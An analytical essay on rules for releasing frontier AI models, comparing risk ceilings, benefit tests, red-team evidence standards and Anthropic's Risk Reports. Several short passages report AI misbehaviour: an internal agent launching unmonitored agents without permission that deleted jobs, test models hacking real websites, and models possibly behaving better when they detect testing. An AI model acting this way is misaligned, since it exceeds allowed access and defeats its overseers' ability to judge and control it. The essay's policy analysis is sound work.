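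Olle Häggström had already compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he considers the 14 days hardly worth commenting on. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likens the new plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This is the argument about careless rivals again, applied to countries. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and the case for it depends on how far behind they are. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was the first in which he called for a slower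 pace, and his plan there included coordination with China on safety.

The White House adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, typically by making it harder for newcomers to compete. The suspicion is reasonable, since the table of payoffs shows that the leading developers would gain from a joint delay. Large companies can also afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones.

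Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). The waiting period is such a rule. It applies to developers whose new models advance the frontier, and a smaller company can catch up while those developers wait. Amodei also opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for harm and would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. An industry that had written the law to protect itself would probably want the opposite on both. The charge is stronger against bans on training, because whoever decides when a model is safe enough also decides which companies may compete.

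## How the comparison enters rules for releasing AI systems

A waiting period applies to every frontier model, however dangerous or useful it is. Whoever decides whether to release a particular system still needs a rule for making that decision from estimates of the risk of deploying it and the risk of not deploying it.

### Ceilings and benefit tests

Under a fixed ceiling, a developer withholds any system whose deployment risk exceeds a stated level, such as 1%, however much good it might do. Under a benefit test without a ceiling, the developer may release a system whenever its deployment risk is below the break-even risk, even if both are high. A regulator can also combine the two, requiring a system to stay below the ceiling and pass the benefit test. British nuclear regulators similarly set an upper limit and require operators to reduce the risk further wherever the cost is reasonable.

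| Situation | Deployment risk | Break-even risk | Ceiling of 1% | Benefit test alone | Ceiling and benefit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better chatbot | 0.5% | 0.1% | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Useful medical system | 0.5% | 2% | Release | Release | Release |
| Only defence against a 5% danger | 3% | 5% | Withhold | Release | Withhold |

The last row is the case that worries people who make the argument from inaction. Without the system, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that nothing else can prevent. Releasing it would lower the total risk from 5% to 3%, but the ceiling forbids release. If both catastrophes would kill everyone, obeying the ceiling results in 160 million more expected deaths (2% of eight billion). The combined rule also forbids release, because a low risk of inaction can make its limit stricter, but a high one can never raise the limit above 1%.

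The argument for a ceiling is that the 5% is an estimate, usually made by the developer. If the true figure were 0.5%, the benefit test would approve a release that raised the danger sixfold. A ceiling limits such mistakes, provided that the estimate of deployment risk is sound. It is therefore a good rule if real emergencies are rarer than false claims of one. For human extinction they probably are, since forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply that even a five-year delay adds 0.1 percentage points or less to the risk. But someone who counts the lifespans of existing people and expects AI to end ageing thinks humanity is always in the last row, and would find a 1% ceiling intolerable.

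Developers can get round each kind of rule. A ceiling on deployment risk tempts them to lower their estimate of that risk, avoid looking for dangers, or split one risky step into several small releases. Outsiders would struggle to catch this. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify.

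A developer can also change its own limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to rewrite or otherwise ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a threshold as crossed when a model is obviously dangerous but technically has not crossed it. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a release is pending. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two revised thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the first acceptable. He worries that the second now covers only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways it might help.

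A benefit test without a ceiling on risk is easier to abuse, because the developer can exaggerate the harm of withholding the system. The developer can compare releasing now with never releasing, count all the harm from a hazard when the system would remove only part of it, or claim credit for a cure that a rival would supply a month later. Many of these benefits are years away, so nobody can check them when the release decision is made. A regulator could reduce the problem by specifying in the rule which alternatives to compare with immediate full release, such as a one-year delay and a release to selected users, and by having someone with no stake in the launch estimate the benefits.

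The combined rule, which sets both a risk ceiling and a benefit test, is the hardest to cheat because the developer has to distort two estimates. But its supporters will face demands for an emergency exception. If the developer can declare the emergency, only the benefit test remains in the cases where the ceiling was supposed to matter.

### From a loss ratio to a number of tests

A release rule also needs a standard of evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives one from two quantities. One is the loss ratio, which is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one needlessly. The other is the prior odds, meaning the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable, as judged before the tests. Releasing the model is the better choice when

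P(unsafe) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

or, put differently, when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 divided by the loss ratio. The tests therefore have to reduce those odds by a factor of

loss ratio × prior odds

Suppose a regulator thinks a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and that the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing. The regulator could then approve the model only if test results lowered the odds that it is unsafe from 1:1 to 1:100 (a probability of about 1%) or less.

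The number of tests this takes depends on how often an unsafe model misbehaves. Kaur's example compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that gives harmful answers half as often. If those rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single harmless answer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.99 / 0.995, which hardly changes them. It takes 915 harmless answers in a row to reduce the odds a hundredfold. The table gives the number of harmless answers needed when starting from even odds. The middle column is Kaur's example, and the other columns use the same formula.

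| Harmful answers from an unsafe model | Loss ratio 10 | Loss ratio 100 | Loss ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 13,806 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 138,145 |

The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first row but far too few for the other two.

The risk of not deploying enters the calculation as the harm from needlessly delaying a safe model. Suppose an unsafe model would certainly kill all eight billion people, and a safe one would prevent all 62 million ordinary deaths a year. The loss ratio, which divides the deaths from releasing the unsafe model by the deaths from delaying the safe one for a year, is then 129. If the safe model would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the ratio is 1,290. For an unsafe model that misbehaves once in 1,000 answers, this raises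 the number of clean tests needed from about 9,700 to about 14,300. A tenfold disagreement about the benefits therefore changes the amount of testing by less than half, while a tenfold disagreement about the failure rate changes it tenfold. People who disagree about how much good AI will do might therefore still agree on how much to test it.

That agreement no longer holds when the two losses are close. If an unsafe model had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss from releasing it would be 80 million lives, compared with 62 million for a year's delay. The ratio would be 1.3, and about 500 clean tests would be enough.

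A developer can easily cheat by choosing overconfident prior odds. With a loss ratio of 100, a company that starts out 99% sure its model is acceptable needs only two clean answers at the 1% harm rate to justify release. Kaur wants companies to publish the loss ratio and prior odds with their results, and to set the decision criteria before testing. That would expose overconfident prior odds but leave open who is entitled to choose them.

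Several practical problems increase the number of prompts needed. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model tends to treat the variants alike. With 25 variants per family and a modest correlation between the answers, a tester needs about 3.4 times as many prompts, or roughly 3,100 instead of 915. Test prompts may also differ from what real users and attackers write. And an "acceptable" model is only half as harmful as an unsafe one, so in the last row of the table, a model that passed could still give about 50 harmful answers per million such requests. For rare harms, a single failure is much more informative than a test with no failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, one harmful answer in 520 provides about 26 times as much evidence as none.

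Tests by skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence that a model is acceptable than a long list of prompts can. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. At those rates, failed attempts by three separate teams would be enough to reduce the odds that a model is unsafe a hundredfold. To measure the first percentage, a company must have the attackers test a model that it knows to be dangerous, and almost no company reports the results of such a test. The calculation also overstates the evidence if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

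### Expected harm in dollars

Kaur's method specifies how much evidence is needed but lets each company define what counts as unsafe. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put companies' definitions on one scale, because a company with a vague or lenient threshold can claim to be as safe as its rivals. OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind uses how much harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its policy's thresholds in February 2026. A common minimum would let auditors compare the companies, and each could still set stricter thresholds.

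For misuse, Anterola and colleagues measure the expected extra harm per year. For each type of attack they calculate

number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

once with the AI system and once without it, and then add up the differences. They multiply the result by a number for how widely the system is available. That number is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own service, less than 1 for a model restricted to trusted users, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download and modify it.

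Suppose criminals carry out a million attacks of one kind a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The total damage is $10 billion a year. If a public model led to 20% more attacks and raised the success rate to 1.2%, the total would rise by $4.4 billion, to $14.4 billion. If limiting the model to vetted customers cut that increase to a tenth, the model would add $440 million.

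Even for cybercrime, the inputs are rough. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimated global cost of about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. The researchers chose the success rates and availability numbers themselves, as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number, and they use the method to identify which evidence is missing. For automated AI research, they stop using expected harm and instead watch for a sudden rise in the rate of AI progress.

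The formula has no term for benefits. It could in principle account for a model that helps defenders, since the model might lower the chance of a successful attack. But in the main cyber calculation, AI only adds attacks and makes some of them more likely to succeed, and the formula has no way to count a benefit such as a cure for cancer. Leaving benefits out is reasonable for a minimum standard, because it prevents a company from offsetting a danger with promises. Anterola and colleagues also say that the calculation helps to set capability thresholds and does not decide releases. Anyone who used it as a release rule would be adopting a fixed ceiling on risk, and would have to defend the effects of that ceiling in an emergency.

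### Benefits in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has publicly weighed risks against benefits twice. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), it rated the risk in four categories as low or very low. It concluded that its work so far would "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because that work kept the company in a position to do several useful things.

Anthropic's list of those useful things includes safety techniques that other developers can copy, advice to governments, research on its models' dangers, and extra effort on products for science, health care and education. Most of the items are not cures or averted wars. Anthropic counts what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry. This is the right comparison, because a benefit that others would supply anyway is no reason for Anthropic to take a risk. A few items have numbers, such as discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profit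 organisations and the more than 10,000 scientists who had used Anthropic's connections to scientific literature within four weeks.

These figures measure activity, and Anthropic does not estimate how many deaths or losses its activities prevent, so nobody can calculate a break-even risk from the report. Anthropic could argue that it doesn't need an estimate while the risk is so small, but it describes the risk only as "very low", without giving a number. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that its models killed everyone, benefits worth 8,000 lives would be enough. If the chance were one in a thousand, the benefits would have to be worth eight million lives, far more than discounts for charities could provide. Anthropic concedes that it may have to rely more on the benefits section if the risks rise.

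The test is also too broad to stop any particular release. The benefits come from being one of the leading AI companies, so any model that keeps Anthropic among the leaders seems to provide them. The company says it does not want to preserve its position no matter what, but it names no level of risk at which it would give that position up. It does acknowledge an important downside: its success may speed up other developers with weaker safeguards. It calls this effect hard to quantify and thinks it unclear whether faster AI development makes the world safer or more dangerous.

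One passage describes a specific decision in which caution could itself do harm. Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping people make known biological weapons, and it considered extending them to novel weapons. It feared that broader filters would slow useful research in the life sciences, and it was unsure whether society would gain overall from pushing the risk down to a very low level. This is a sensible, small-scale use of the argument from inaction, because the choice is about how strict a filter should be and the company can loosen or tighten it later.

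By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. This is the risk that AI systems cause serious harm by pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test. According to Mowshowitz, the benefits it cites include support for safety laws, its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, strong safeguards, openness about its models, and the careful release of a powerful hacking model. His summary doesn't estimate what these benefits are worth. He thinks Anthropic plainly cannot be objective about this, although he can see both sides.

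Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic did put numbers on one risk, that of a novel biological weapon far deadlier than Covid-19, by multiplying three chances. A capable group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to make such a weapon, the attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and there is then a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is used or escapes. For a single group, that gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The overall range of estimates, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would fit about ten such groups. Mowshowitz considers even the upper end too low. An outsider cannot check the verdict when the risk estimate spans a factor of 400 and the benefits are described mainly as good deeds. One would also need to know how much of the danger AI adds.

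Anthropic's separate *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is more concrete. For example, staff at the World Health Organization's Africa office now use Claude, Anthropic's model, to write their report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid group's dashboards, built with Claude, revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. To include these achievements in a calculation, one would need to know how many deaths they prevented.

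### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research in a way that led to catastrophe. METR agreed, persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for its models, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

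The August reviews follow the same pattern. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had access to a private version of the report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

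If the risk is low because models are limited, it will rise as they improve, and a cost-benefit test that was met in August may not be met a year later with the same safeguards. The three reviews also cover only risk. METR did not review Anthropic's account of the benefits, about which outsiders have less information than they do about the risks.

The risk side of the comparison has already needed correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons did not run on some of contractors' work with Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz estimates that about 50,000 people were involved. The February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, "very low but not negligible", was therefore based on protection that was partly missing. In August the company called the biological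 risk low but not negligible. There is no sign that anyone used the gap to build a weapon, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but the gap is still a good reason to keep some margin between an estimated risk and the limit.

### Giving defenders the first turn

A company can limit access to a dangerous model or slow its release instead of choosing only between full release and withholding it. Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's policy no longer had a threshold for cyberattacks, so the restriction was not required by one. Axios reports that OpenAI took a comparable step, slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

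A restricted release can pass a benefit test that a full release would fail. Suppose that releasing a model to everyone carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and brings benefits worth only 0.5% of everything at stake, so it fails the test. If releasing the model only to trusted defenders kept three-fifths of the benefits at a tenth of the risk, the benefits would be 0.3% and the risk 0.1%, and the restricted release would pass. A developer that considered only full release or no release would withhold the model and lose those benefits.

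Anthropic's Public Benefit Report says that defenders using Claude found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software. The comparison should count the harm averted rather than the flaws found. Finding a flaw averts harm only if someone repairs it before attackers exploit it, and only if attackers would otherwise have found it. The value of giving defenders a head start therefore depends on how many repairs reach users before comparable models spread. A long list of known, unrepaired flaws would also be useful to anyone who stole it.

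Restrictions on access can also fail. Mowshowitz describes how a few contractors exploited a weakness to obtain a key to Mythos Preview that let them talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic checked the records and judged the risk low. A multiplier for trusted access, like the one Anterola and colleagues use, should therefore reflect how the restriction works in practice, including such failures.

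### Models that stay inside the company

In August Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest Claude model on sale at the time. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Axios reports that Anthropic describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions and has no plans to release it, but that staff use it heavily for programming, data generation and longer independent tasks.

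Keeping a model inside a company prevents public misuse but not theft, sabotage by the model itself, or a dangerous acceleration of AI research. Mowshowitz thinks it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2, and he objects that Anthropic's security measures are not meant to stop attacks by states. Internal use has also gone wrong recently in less dramatic ways. In one case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran unmonitored and without asking for permission, and people noticed only after other jobs had been deleted. In another case, models under test had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites.

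Suppose that using such a model internally carries a 0.6% risk of catastrophe and that releasing it publicly would add 0.4 percentage points. Withholding it would then remove less than half of the risk, while the public would lose most of the direct benefit. A rule that applies only to releases would let the company take the 0.6% risk without any test. This is a reason to apply the ceiling and the benefit test as soon as staff begin to use a model. It is also a reason to ask who benefits, because internal use gives the company faster research and perhaps better safety work but exposes everyone to the risk.

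In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a second framework that is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the second framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it also lets the company set its limit on risk after seeing the model.

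### Catastrophic and acceptable risk in law

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to a summary by Anterola and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Anthropic addresses this legal definition in separate documents from its Risk Reports, which use "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

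A rule that sets a ceiling on risk as a percentage also has to state how severe the outcome is, because a ceiling that is sensible for a small accident would be absurd for human extinction. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 51 people amounts to about half an expected death, while a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

SB 53's definition of catastrophe does not count benefits, so a model that contributed to 51 deaths would meet it even if the model also saved a million lives. That does not make such a model illegal, because the law sets no probability of catastrophe above which a developer must withhold a system. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks and to follow it. A company could try to include a test in its framework that weighs benefits against these risks, and the public could read it.

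The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to setting a ceiling, because it requires that a model's risks be acceptable. Its wording focuses on the model's own dangers and gives a signatory no obvious way to count the diseases the model might cure against those dangers. But signatories propose their own criteria, so one could argue that a risk is acceptable because withholding the model would be worse. European officials would then have to decide whether to allow that argument. If they did, they would need their own estimate of the harm the model would prevent.
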